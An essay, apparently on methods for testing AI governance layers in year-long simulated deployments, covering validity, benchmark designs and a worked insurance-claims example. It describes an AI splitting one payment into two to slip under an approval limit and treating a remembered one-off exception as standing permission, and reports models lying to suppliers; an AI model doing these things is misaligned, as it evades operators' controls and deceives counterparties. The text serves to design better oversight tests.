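# Testing AI governance in a simulated year: what a 365-day synthetic deployment can and cannot show about long-run behaviour

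## What a simulated year of AI governance is, and the four kinds of validity

A simulated year is a test in which an AI system passes through 365 days of simulated time, usually within hours or days of real time. A program supplies events, such as a customer writing in, a supplier failing to deliver or a contract expiring. The AI system must handle each situation, or *scenario*, and the consequences carry over into later days. Researchers and companies use these tests to learn how an AI system behaves over a long period, and whether the controls on it keep working, before anyone depends on it.

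"AI governance" here means the *governance layer* an organisation places around one deployed AI system: the rules, permission checks, monitors, escalations to people and audit records. The term often refers more broadly to laws and regulators. A shop might let an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools such as email or a payment system) refund up to £50 on its own, require a human to approve anything larger, and log every refund. An action that breaks such a rule is a *violation*. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for AI experiments whose design calls for most of these parts, with automatic approval for low-risk roles, manual review for sensitive ones, and logs of user actions and data access.

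The governance layer sits outside the model. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, distinguish intrinsic guardrails such as training, which shape what a model is disposed to do, from external ones, which limit what it is able to do whatever its disposition. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) formalises external control. It defines a policy as a function that takes the agent's path so far and its proposed next action, and returns the probability of a violation. A policy engine then keeps the expected violations across a fleet of agents within an acceptable bound. The path, which becomes very long over a year of work, matters because an action can be harmless alone and forbidden in context. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer's medical file and to email an outside supplier, but perhaps not to send the email straight after reading the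 file.

### Why anyone simulates a year

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that short tests miss *drift*, a gradual change in an AI system's behaviour over a long period of operation. In their account, small biases in tool use or risk tolerance compound over weeks and months through the agent's memory and its dealings with other agents. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the simulated towns they compared had visibly diverged within the first week.

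Other failures take months to appear because they are rare. A fault with a 1% chance of occurring in any given month has about an 11% chance of occurring at least once in a year. Many short tests, each starting afresh, would find such a fault just as well as a year-long run. Only failures that depend on accumulated history require an unbroken year, such as when an agent's notes to itself slowly fill up with a wrong reading of the refund rule. Anyone proposing a simulated year should say which sort of failure they are looking for.

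Another reason to simulate is a lack of real data. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, simulated hospitals because deployment data for their proposed governance scheme "does not yet exist". Even where logs exist, the interesting failures may be hard to find in them. For that reason, *MI9* (2025), which presents another governance framework for agents, used artificial activity logs written by a language model in its evaluation.

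Real failures also do harm. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point to deployed agents that have attacked websites and taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. No shop would switch off its payment checks for a year to see what they prevent, but it can do so in a simulation. The comparison is fair if the versions with and without the governance layer share a *seed*, the number that fixes a simulation's random events. Both versions then face the same customers and the same late deliveries.

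*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) treats simulation as the basis for deciding whether to deploy an agent, and runtime governance as the constraint on how the agent acts afterwards. A simulated year with the governance layer switched on tests the agent and that layer together, so a good result applies only to that combination. Changing the model or loosening the rules requires a new test.

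### Four designs

Simulations of deployed AI differ a great deal in what they keep real. Four designs recur in the literature.

In a *coded world*, a real AI model makes the decisions and a program computes their consequences. For example, in Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from Andon Labs, a model manages a vending-machine business for a full simulated year. The research group Epoch AI tracks the benchmark's results. The model's choices and memory lapses are real, but the designers invent the customers, suppliers, and prices, and decide how often problems occur.

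In an *assumed-behaviour model*, the builders choose how often an agent goes wrong and how often each control detects it, and a computer repeatedly draws random events from those probabilities. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation, and no working AI is involved. The hospital study by Prakash and colleagues is an example. At most, the model's structure, meaning which control should catch which failure, is taken from the real world. The rates are assumptions, so the size of the benefit in the results depends on what the builders put in.

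An *agent society* consists of many AI agents that live together and make their own rules, as in Emergence World, where agents draft proposals and vote on them. The agents really make choices and write rules, but the town and its stakes are invented. Researchers observe what governance the agents develop, whereas a company imposes its own governance layer. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) shows how much the results can depend on the invented setting. Five agents share a fishery and vote on rules that software then executes. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed everyone. Such results measure how well agents can run a community and are little evidence of whether an operator's permission checks work.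 In the original Emergence World, an agent could report a crime at the police station and nothing would happen. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt it with enforced rules, which brought the design closer to testing an operator's controls.

*Replay* has a new model produce the next response in recorded real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes its use on ChatGPT traffic. The users and their requests are real, and the made-up parts are mostly the replies of simulated tools. But a recorded user can't react to the new model's answer, so nothing accumulates from one day to the next. Replay is therefore, strictly speaking, an alternative to a simulated year.

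Of these examples, only Vending-Bench 2 covers 365 days. The hospital simulation stops after six months, and the published Emergence World study stops after fifteen days. Unlike an actual deployment, none of the designs involves both real people and real elapsed time.

### Four kinds of validity

The vocabulary for judging such studies comes from the social sciences. Campbell and Stanley distinguished two kinds of validity in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this specific instance, and they called it "the basic minimum" without which nobody can interpret an experiment. External validity concerns which other populations and settings the effect extends to. Cook and Campbell expanded the list to four kinds in 1979, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) gave the four their now standard definitions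 in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*.

Shadish and colleagues argue that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs or methods. Their opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to subtle cues from people about when to start and stop. Hans did tap the right number of times, but people were wrong to conclude that he could calculate. Similarly, calling a simulation valid has no definite meaning until someone specifies the conclusion being drawn from it.

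*Statistical conclusion validity* is about whether the data are enough to tell an effect from chance. Suppose an AI system commits 30 violations in a simulated year without the governance layer and 20 with it. One *run* (a complete pass through the simulated period) of each is not enough to show whether the layer helped. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large variation between runs with identical rules, and conclude that studies of agent societies need several runs per condition. Counting more events within a run is less useful than adding runs, because a bad decision on day 40 affects what happens on day 41. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a test of governance software on artificial cases, handles a similar problem well. It has 60,000 cases, 2,000 from each of 30 seeds, but computes its margins of error from the 30 seed-level results because the cases are not independent draws from a real deployment.

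*Internal validity* is the question of whether the governance layer, and not something else, caused the result. Campbell and Stanley list eight threats to it, several of which apply directly to a simulated year. "History" means outside events that coincide with the treatment, such as a major supplier going bankrupt only in the run without the governance layer. "Instrumentation" means a change in the measuring device, which here could be a new version of the *grader* (the program, language model or person that decides whether an action was a violation). Campbell and Stanley judge a study that observes a single treated group once, with no comparison, to be of "almost no scientific value". A company that puts its AI through one simulated year with all controls on, and reports that few violations occurred, has run that study. Detailed daily logs don't make up for the missing comparison, and Campbell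 and Stanley call collecting such detail about a single case "misplaced precision".

Matched runs are much better, but a study still needs enough of them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared worlds in which a signed record could prove a reported crime with worlds that relied on witnesses, pairing the runs by seed. The worlds with signed records had fewer crimes in four of five pairs. The comparison is sensible, but a fair coin would land heads at least four times in five throws about 19% of the time.

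*Construct validity* is whether a study's scores measure what the researchers say they measure. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), which examines failures of this kind in simulated trade between AI agents, describes it as the relation between an intended concept and the way a study puts that concept into practice. If a simulated year scores its governance layer by the number of violations caught, the score goes up when the layer gets better at catching them, but also when the AI behaves worse. In the strictest condition of the study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, software refused every criminal action before it took effect, so every run ended with zero crimes. The software had refused 341 attempts across 18 runs, so the zero reflects the software's blocking and would badly mislead anyone who read it as a measure of the agents' conduct. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests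 a governance layer for robots, acknowledges a related weakness: its scores are proxies, and they rest on violations that the researchers injected, since no failures arose on their own.

*External validity* is whether the result holds outside the study, which for a simulated year means in real deployment. A governance layer that works perfectly when it sends forty cases a day to a simulated supervisor who answers at once may work less well with a human supervisor who has a queue, takes breaks and increasingly approves cases out of habit. Technical measurements can also change. In the *Harnessing Embodied Agents* simulation, the checks added less than a microsecond, whereas passing messages on a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call.

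Relations of cause and effect can also fail to travel between kinds of subject. Research on people finds that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Yet when Hyland-Wood and colleagues punished their AI agents, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time. (One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in that experiment, so this is close to being an observation about a single offender, and one whose prompt encouraged crime.)

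Construct and external validity are easy to confuse, and the methodologist Charles Reichardt has argued that in this scheme they amount to the same thing. *The Campbellian construct validity* (2024) disputes this. The simulated supervisor, a script that approves requests instantly, shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Construct validity concerns whether the script in the study should be called a "supervisor", while external validity concerns whether the governance layer would still reduce violations with a person in that role, which the study never tested.

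Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. Shadish and colleagues observe that standardising a treatment makes it clearer what the treatment was, but makes the finding less applicable where practice is not standardised. If the designers of a simulated year fix every event in advance, two versions of a system face identical conditions and the comparison is clean. But fixed events can't reflect how an AI's conduct affects what happens next in a real business, where customers who get a bad answer leave.

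### Verification, validation and the limits of both

A study can fail on a more basic level if its simulated world is wrong. Simulation engineers guard against this with *verification* and *validation*. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) defines verification as ensuring that the computer program and its implementation are correct, and validation as showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended application. To verify a simulated year, a team checks that an invoice due on day 30 falls due on day 30, or that the same seed produces the same events twice. A correctly programmed year can still be a poor model of a real business, so to validate it the team has to compare it with evidence from outside the program, such as whether simulated customers demand refunds about as often as real ones.

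Sargent argues that a model should be validated for a specific purpose, because a model that is good enough for one question may be useless for another. Its builders should therefore specify the accuracy they need before building it, or very early on, and validate the model separately for each question. For example, a simulated year might reliably rank two sets of permission rules but predict poorly how many violations the better set will allow in practice.

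In Sargent's account, validation depends most on whether anyone can observe the real system. High confidence usually requires comparing the model's output with the system's behaviour under several different conditions. When that is impossible, researchers can only explore how the model behaves and compare it with other models. Many simulated years are run because deployment data is lacking, and the same lack prevents anyone from validating them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made a comparison between models when they checked that their rebuilt town reproduced the results of the original. This was a reasonable check on the rebuilding, but it doesn't show whether either town resembles a real group of deployed agents.

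Even if the data do arrive and match, the match proves less than it seems to, according to Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They wrote about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, some used to assess sites for nuclear waste, but they remark in passing that the same probably applies to many models in artificial intelligence.

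They argue that one can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where every relevant factor is known and fixed, as in a mathematical proof. Models of the natural world are open, because their inputs are incomplete and they depend on side assumptions that nobody can fully check. Concluding that a model is right because we observe what it predicts is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the observation might have another cause. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel out. In a simulated year, for example, the customers might be too polite and the scenarios too hard, with the number of violations coming out right by accident. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) makes the same point about social simulations built on language models, where agreement on totals does not show that the individual agents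 produce those totals for the right reasons.

A good fit is even weaker evidence when the team has tuned the simulation to produce it, for example by adjusting the temper of its simulated customers until the program reproduces last quarter's complaints. Oreskes and colleagues call this "forced empirical adequacy". A good fit to the past also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models whose forecasts researchers later compared with what happened, and none was accurate. This is a small sample from a distant field, but the usual causes of failure, a wrong picture of the system or a change that nobody foresaw, are not specific to groundwater. A business that swaps its AI model or launches a new product undergoes the same kind of change.

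A model can still be *confirmed* by degrees. Each match with observation makes the model more probable, and varied matches count for more than repeated ones, but the support is always partial. Not everyone accepts so strict a view. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) records that some authors think models can be validated, others that they can only be invalidated, and others that validation is impossible. Part of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. Sargent asks that a model be accurate enough for a stated purpose, and grants that success under many conditions does not guarantee success under all of them. Oreskes and colleagues object chiefly to the suggestion that a model has been proven true, especially when public safety depends on it.

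Oreskes and colleagues still see uses for models, which can help people explore "what if" questions and find where real measurements are most needed. They think models are most useful for challenging what their users already believe. For a governance layer, that would mean searching the simulated year for a violation that nobody had planned for, then checking whether the real controls would allow it too.

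## How a simulated year is built and run

A simulated year runs as a loop. With a governance layer in place, the loop looks roughly like this:

```
fix the seed; create the world, an event queue and an empty log
while the clock is within the 365 days:
    move the clock to the next decision point
    events = newly generated events + queued events that are now due
    show the AI the events, its recent history and its saved notes
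    until the AI ends its turn:
        the AI proposes an action (a tool call)
        the governance layer checks it:
            allow    -> update the world, queue any delayed consequences
            block    -> tell the AI that it may not do this
            escalate -> ask the supervisor, queue the answer
        log the action, the verdict and the result
grade the log
```

Published simulations fill in these steps quite differently, and the choices affect which failures can show up at all.

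### The clock, the events and the queue

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the forerunner of Vending-Bench 2, ties the clock to the AI's actions. Each tool call takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the AI can also skip to the next morning. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of an online shop, advances the clock by the hour and lets the AI act every twelve hours. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the AI runs a startup and advances the clock itself, jumping each time to the next scheduled event, such as payday. On a fixed timetable, an AI that stops working leaves a visible gap in the log. A clock that jumps from event to event skips most of the quiet days, so researchers can't see whether the AI would have forgotten a routine check on those days.

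New events usually come from random draws around a formula. For each product on sale, MerchantBench computes an expected number of orders:

```
expected orders per hour =
      the product's demand that day × the share falling in that hour
    × effect of the shop's rating × effect of the listing's age
    × (price ÷ reference price)^(−elasticity)
```

Elasticity measures how strongly buyers react to price. With an elasticity of 2, doubling the price cuts orders to a quarter. The program then draws the actual number of orders from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that arrive at a known average rate.

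A seed makes these draws repeatable, but one seed is not enough to give two versions of a system the same year. Suppose a single stream of random numbers feeds the whole simulation, and on day 12 the governance layer blocks an order. The program no longer draws a delivery delay for that order, so the next customer gets that number instead, and every later draw shifts by one place. Within days the runs with and without the layer have different customers. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a 500-day simulation of a software company, avoids this by giving each part of the world its own random number generator. Under a given seed, for example, repeated market research always uncovers the same customer groups in the same order, whatever else the company has done.

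The queue holds consequences that have not happened yet. When a customer places an order in MerchantBench, the program immediately determines whether it will end normally, in a cancellation, in a refund or in a bad review, but doesn't reveal the outcome until the scheduled date. The shop pays its supplier immediately and receives the customer's money only after delivery and a further delay. The AI therefore has to wait for feedback, as a real merchant would, but nothing the shop does after the sale can prevent a bad review.

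The program should log the relevant state of the world along with each of the AI's actions, so that the grader doesn't have to guess whether an action broke the rules. For example, whether a refund was allowed may depend on the refund limit that day, the customer's earlier refunds and what the AI had been able to read.

### What happens when a year takes a few hours

Most runs of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours of real time and about 25 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They stopped after 2,000 messages, and the longest-lasting model reached only day 222. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens.

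No model can keep all of that in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an outside summary of the benchmark, gives the limit in Vending-Bench 2 as 69,000 tokens, after which the program trims the history. That is around a thousandth of what the model writes in a run, and the model loses the rest unless it saves it. The original Vending-Bench showed the model its last 30,000 tokens and gave it a scratchpad and two databases for notes. He et al. cut the history to the last 20 turns, with a scratchpad as the only lasting memory. MerchantBench has each model summarise its own history.

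A simulated year is therefore partly a test of note-taking, though the evidence on how much memory matters is mixed. He et al. found that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success, but this is a correlation across twelve models, and a model that keeps good notes may well be better at everything else too. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns and when the context window filled up.

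Notes can also do damage, because a model relies on what it wrote earlier. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones, an effect the simulation doesn't include. The model kept to this theory for most of the year, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots on day 282. It noticed the mistake only when the clock passed day 285.

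The same mechanism affects exceptions to rules. The model's standing instructions stay in its context window all year, but if a supervisor grants a one-off exception on day 30, the exception and its limits soon drop out, leaving only what the AI wrote down. By summer, the AI could treat a note such as "Supervisor approved refund above limit" as a general permission. An external governance layer should catch this because it keeps its own copy of the rules. A test that repeats every rule in every message would never produce this failure.

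Compression makes a simulated year affordable, but one run can still cost hundreds of dollars. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports provider fees per simulated year of $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Five runs with a governance layer and five without would cost $1,040 with the cheapest of these models and $8,100 with the most expensive, excluding fees for any models that play customers or grade the log.

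### Which parts should be code

Ordinary code can run the simulated world, or a language model can generate it as the year proceeds. A language model is easier to set up, because the designer can prompt it to play a supplier and it will answer any email the AI sends. But if the model also generates the facts of the world, its output will eventually contain contradictions. Its replies might describe an insurance policy as covering flooding on day 12 and as excluding it on day 200, and the grader would then record a violation that the simulation had caused.

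An agent's claims can also sway a language model that runs part of the simulation. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, using facts about real wholesalers from a search engine. Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic verbal promises. An agent that promises enormous future orders might get a discount that no real wholesaler would give, and its profits would then reflect how easily another language model was persuaded. CEO-Bench instead uses explicit rules to produce almost every outcome. For example, a customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum that customer accepts at its price.

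Some simulations combine fixed code with a language model. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another year-long shop simulation, code decides every supplier price, every concession and whether to accept an offer, while a language model only turns those decisions into dialogue. AutoControl Arena also keeps the world's state in code and leaves only the narrative to a model. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o estimates three numbers for each product (a reference price, base sales and price elasticity). The program stores these estimates and calculates sales from them with a formula, so they stay the same all year even if they are wrong.

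Code should generally handle anything that a grader will check or that has to be the same next month, such as balances, dates, contract terms, permissions, and who approved what. A model can safely write the wording of a complaint or the small talk in a negotiation, though the result may not resemble a real complaint. Even then, the code should set the facts before the model writes around them, and a check should confirm that the model hasn't changed a date or an amount.

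A fully coded world also has a drawback, since it can't respond sensibly to actions its designers didn't anticipate, and these are often the interesting ones in a governance test. If the AI tries to persuade a supplier to split an invoice in two to get under an approval limit, a model playing the supplier can agree or refuse, but a fixed set of coded replies may not cover the request. The sensible compromise is to let the model hold that conversation and have code decide how any resulting invoice affects the accounts.

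### Two designs in full

Vending-Bench 2 gives an AI model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Andon Labs added several difficulties after operating real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, normally averaged over five runs.

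Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. Over six runs each, GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Gemini 4 Carbon led by mid-November with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by a Chinese technology outlet. Claude Fable 5.2, which recognised the test, came twelfth with $9,628. Small gaps on this leaderboard mean little. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but its average has a listed margin of $2,094 either way.

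The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding cheap stock. In early 2025, by contrast, every model in the original Vending-Bench failed in some runs. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if it had closed the business, then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee was still being charged. The best models still earn far less than they might. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the best model's average. That estimate is a calculation ($206 a day for 302 days), and no person has earned that amount in the simulation.

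MerchantBench does have human results. Shi and colleagues built it from 98,843 product records belonging to 36,576 suppliers on 1688, a large Chinese wholesale marketplace. Each record includes a year of real daily demand, from June 2025 to May 2026, so the simulated market reflects shopping festivals and the slump at the Spring Festival. The AI starts with 2,000 yuan in cash, a deposit of 1,000 yuan and room for 50 products. It has 26 tools for finding products, setting prices, and checking money, suppliers and orders. If unpaid fines use up the deposit, the shop closes.

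The researchers tested eight models, each under two agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools and memory), and ran each pairing three times, for a total of 48 simulated years. The best configuration, Qwen3.7-Max in a framework called Hermes, finished with an average of 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan that human participants averaged. There were only three human participants, and none had run an online shop before. A simple program that followed fixed rules, checking the shop daily and filling empty slots from the market report, made 24,480 yuan and beat six of the sixteen AI configurations.

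Averaged over the eight models, final assets were 53.3% higher with the Hermes framework than with the more basic alternative, and for Qwen3.7-Max they nearly tripled. A year-long result therefore reflects the model's memory and tools as well as the model itself.

Several agents gradually stopped working. The researchers measured the share of decision windows in which an agent used at least one tool, and recorded its lowest value over any 30-day stretch. The human participants scored 100%, and the AI configurations ranged from 10.6% to 99.4%. In its weaker framework, Qwen3.7-Max was active in 68% of windows in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. Some agents stopped looking for new products and only reacted when a supplier changed something. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows, although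 it still had workable options.

Inactivity does not fully explain the poor results. The top-earning configuration was active in only 22.2% of windows during its quietest month, and the busiest one earned about a third less. Agents also differed in how they used late feedback. In the runs Shi and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced refunds and complaints to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product on sale for further observation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. The human participants went further and looked for a substitute that would appeal to the same customers.

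YC-Bench makes late feedback harder to interpret. The AI runs a startup that begins with $200,000 and takes on contracts, but roughly a third of its clients are dishonest and secretly increase the work after the AI accepts. These clients offer attractive pay, so the AI can identify them only from its own record of failed jobs. Twelve models completed three runs each, and five made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with $1.27 million, while half of the models accepted dishonest clients' jobs more often than random choice would have. In CEO-Bench, which is harder still, the company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the AI has 34 tools but never directly sees how satisfied its customers are. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million in their best runs, and no model beat a fixed-rule baseline.

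### Where the governance layer goes

All of these simulations test competence, meaning whether an AI can run a business coherently for a year. They don't test governance. Vending-Bench 2 instructs the model that only its bank balance counts, and some models that scored well lied to suppliers. A model can also be good at one part of running a business and poor at another. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud.

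The natural place to add a governance layer to such a simulation is between the AI's proposed tool call and the code that carries it out, where the action is fully specified but hasn't happened yet. Finding every such point takes some care. In the original Vending-Bench, the AI buys goods by emailing the supplier an account number to charge, so a layer that checked only a payment tool would miss every purchase. The AI also sets prices and collects cash through a sub-agent, a second AI that takes written instructions. A price limit would have to apply to the sub-agent's tool calls, because the main AI's call contains only a sentence of instructions.

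In Vending-Bench 2, the AI is told that the company will give it no further help or support. A governance test would therefore have to add a simulated supervisor for the AI to escalate to, and a delay before the supervisor answers. If answers come back instantly, asking for approval doesn't slow the AI down, and the test can't show whether it would rather avoid asking.

The governance layer must also have access only to the records that a real one would have. The program running the simulation contains data on which clients are dishonest and which orders will end in refunds, and the grader may use that data. But a governance layer that could look up the hidden label "fraudulent" would perform very well in the simulation and fail in deployment, where no such label exists.

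An AI that has stopped working breaks no rules, so the activity data from MerchantBench matter here too. Kimi K2.6 could not have committed any violations in its 355 idle windows, and a report of violations per month would make its conduct appear to improve. Totals can also make busier shops look worse. MerchantBench fines shops for late deliveries and similar failures, and the human participants paid the most, an average of 5,622 yuan against 1,295 for the best AI configuration. But they handled almost five times as many orders and paid slightly less per order.

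### An example: 200 insurance claims a day

Consider an insurer that wants an AI to settle home insurance claims. The AI handles 200 claims a day, every day, which makes 73,000 cases in a simulated year. Its governance layer has four parts:

- A permission check lets the AI pay up to £1,000 on its own and sends anything larger to a human claims handler.
- A second check blocks payment if the policy was not in force on the day of the damage.
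- A monitor looks for patterns across several actions.
- An audit record stores every decision with the AI's reason for it.

On day 40, the generator creates a £1,400 claim for a burst pipe. The code sets the facts, including that the pipe was already leaking before the policy began, which is hidden from both the AI and the layer. A language model then writes the customer's letter. The AI reads the letter, the policy and its own notes, and proposes to pay. The amount is over £1,000, so the layer escalates the claim, and the program queues the claims handler's answer for the next day. On day 41 the approval arrives and the program makes the payment. It also queues a plumber's report for day 95, which will reveal the old leak and give the AI a reason to check similar claims more carefully.

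Suppose the AI has learned that escalation takes a day, so it proposes two payments of £700 instead. Each is within the limit. Only the monitor, which adds up the payments on each claim, can detect that together they avoid the approval rule. The grader should count a violation even if the monitor misses it, so the grader has to work from the log and the rules rather than the layer's own verdicts.

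If each claim takes five model calls (to look up the policy, check past claims, propose a payment, write to the customer and save a note), one year-long run needs 365,000 calls, about 60 to 120 times the number of messages in a run of Vending-Bench 2. At each model's average cost per message in that benchmark, a run would cost roughly $6,000 to $13,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $49,000 to $99,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Handling the claims one after another would also take 38 to 76 real days at the original Vending-Bench's pace of 9 to 18 seconds per message.

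The insurer could have 200 copies of the AI work through each day's claims at the same time, which would shorten the run to between five and nine hours. But the copies could not learn from one another until the day was over, and a rule that depends on a running total would be harder to enforce. With a daily budget of £100,000, all 200 copies might check the balance in the morning, see the full amount and start paying claims that together exceed it. The simulation should include this problem if the insurer plans to deploy many copies at once, but running copies in parallel would test a different system if it plans to use a single AI that takes claims in order.

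## Simulations in which the AI's behaviour is assumed

A single simulated year with a working AI would cost the insurer thousands of dollars. The Monte Carlo design replaces the AI with a few probabilities. The modeller sets the chance of each kind of failure for every month or every interaction, and a laptop could then simulate a thousand years in minutes.

The governance layer is a probability too: the chance that it catches a failure. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each month of losing the employee responsible for it, and the layer catches 80% of such cases. The monthly chance of an uncaught case is then 5% × 20%, or 1%. In outline, the program looks like this:

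```
for each run:
    for each month:
        add new agents at random
        for each agent and each kind of event:
            the event happens with probability p
            if it happens, the layer catches it with probability d
        record the month's indicators
```

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of AI providers and their customers, generates incidents in a similar way. It starts from a 20% chance per round and adjusts this for how much the providers devote to safety.

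### The hospital simulation

Prakash and colleagues used this design to evaluate Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM), their proposed governance scheme for hospitals. UALM combines a register of agents and their owners, rules for settling conflicts between agents, limits on access to patient data, real-time checks on actions, and a process for retiring agents and revoking their credentials.

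The simulation covers three invented organisations: a community hospital with 150 beds and 4 AI agents, a regional system with 400 beds and 10 agents, and an academic centre with 800 beds and 22 agents. Each adds between 1 and 3.5 agents a month on average. Each organisation goes through four conditions: no governance, the register alone, a generic framework based on guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and the full scheme. The main evaluation has 12,000 runs, 1,000 for each pairing of organisation and condition.

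Seven kinds of event can happen to an agent. The most likely is that it strays from its approved scope, with a base probability of 8% a month. It may also access too much patient data (6%), lose its owner (5%), duplicate another agent (4%), receive malicious instructions hidden in its input (4%), contradict another agent (3%) or lose its vendor's support (2%). Some of these probabilities are higher for agents with more access to patient data or more clinical importance. Prakash and colleagues state that all of them are assumptions.

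Each month the program records seven indicators:

- the share of agents with a named owner
- the time taken to revoke a retired agent's credentials
- the share of tool calls with a logged policy decision
- the share of agents running without an owner
- the share of workflows limited to the minimum patient data
- the share of agents outside their approved configuration
- the number of incidents per agent

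Prakash and colleagues stop at six months because hospitals usually begin with a pilot of about that length, and because a longer run would depend on long-term assumptions "that cannot yet be empirically calibrated". Anyone extending such a model to 365 days would have to answer that objection.

Each of the main results looks strong but depends directly on an assumption. The credential and logging figures are for the 400-bed organisation in month six.

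| Result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| The full scheme detected 62–74% of events | The modellers gave it detection rates of 78–92%, reduced during the first months of adoption |
| Incidents fell by 56–63% compared with no governance | Without governance, nothing detects or mitigates events |
| Revoking credentials took 3.1 days, against 15.5 under the generic framework | Only the full scheme automates the retirement of agents |
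| The scheme logged 86.5% of tool calls, against 54.9% | The full scheme enforces logging, and the generic framework has "moderate" logging |
| Only the full scheme reached the second level of a maturity scale, in 18–21% of runs | The modellers set the scale's thresholds and also the capabilities that meet or miss them |

The detection result can be approximately reproduced by hand. The scheme's assumed effectiveness rises from 50% in the first month to 97% in the sixth, and averages 78%. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by 78% gives 61–72%, close to the reported 62–74%. The small difference probably arises because the number of agents grows, which gives more weight to the later months, when the scheme is more effective. Prakash and colleagues call the reported figures "observed detection rates", but the program produced them by multiplying its inputs.

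They also tested whether the results were robust by making events half as common or 1.5 times as common, and by changing how fast the number of agents grew. The fall in incidents stayed between 56% and 63%. But all four conditions share those settings, so the comparison could hardly have changed. A layer that catches 80% of events does so whether they are rare or frequent. The four conditions differ in their detection rates, which stayed fixed.

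A second test did vary the strength of governance, by changing how quickly the hospital adopts the scheme. This had by far the largest effect:

| Adoption of the scheme | Assumed effectiveness in month 6 | Incidents per agent in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 72% | 0.198 |
| Stalled halfway | 74% | 0.186 |
| Default | 97% | 0.111 |
| Fast | 99% | 0.106 |

Prakash and colleagues advise managers that governance needs sustained commitment. This may well be true, but the simulation represents stalled adoption only as a curve that stops at 74%, with no staff who lose interest. They also report that stalled adoption loses about 80% of the benefits, but their own figures imply a loss of a little under half. If an incident rate of 0.111 is 60% below the rate without governance, as they report, then the rate without governance is about 0.28. A stalled scheme, at 0.186, would still prevent about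 a third of incidents, compared with 60% at the lower rate.

### Agent Drift

How long a test should run depends heavily on how quickly drift sets in. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions across 847 simulated workflows, in which several agents work together on tasks such as financial analysis. Drifting workflows completed 50.6% of their tasks, against 87.3% for stable ones. The paper's conclusion describes this gap of 36.7 percentage points as a "42% reduction", which is the relative decrease.

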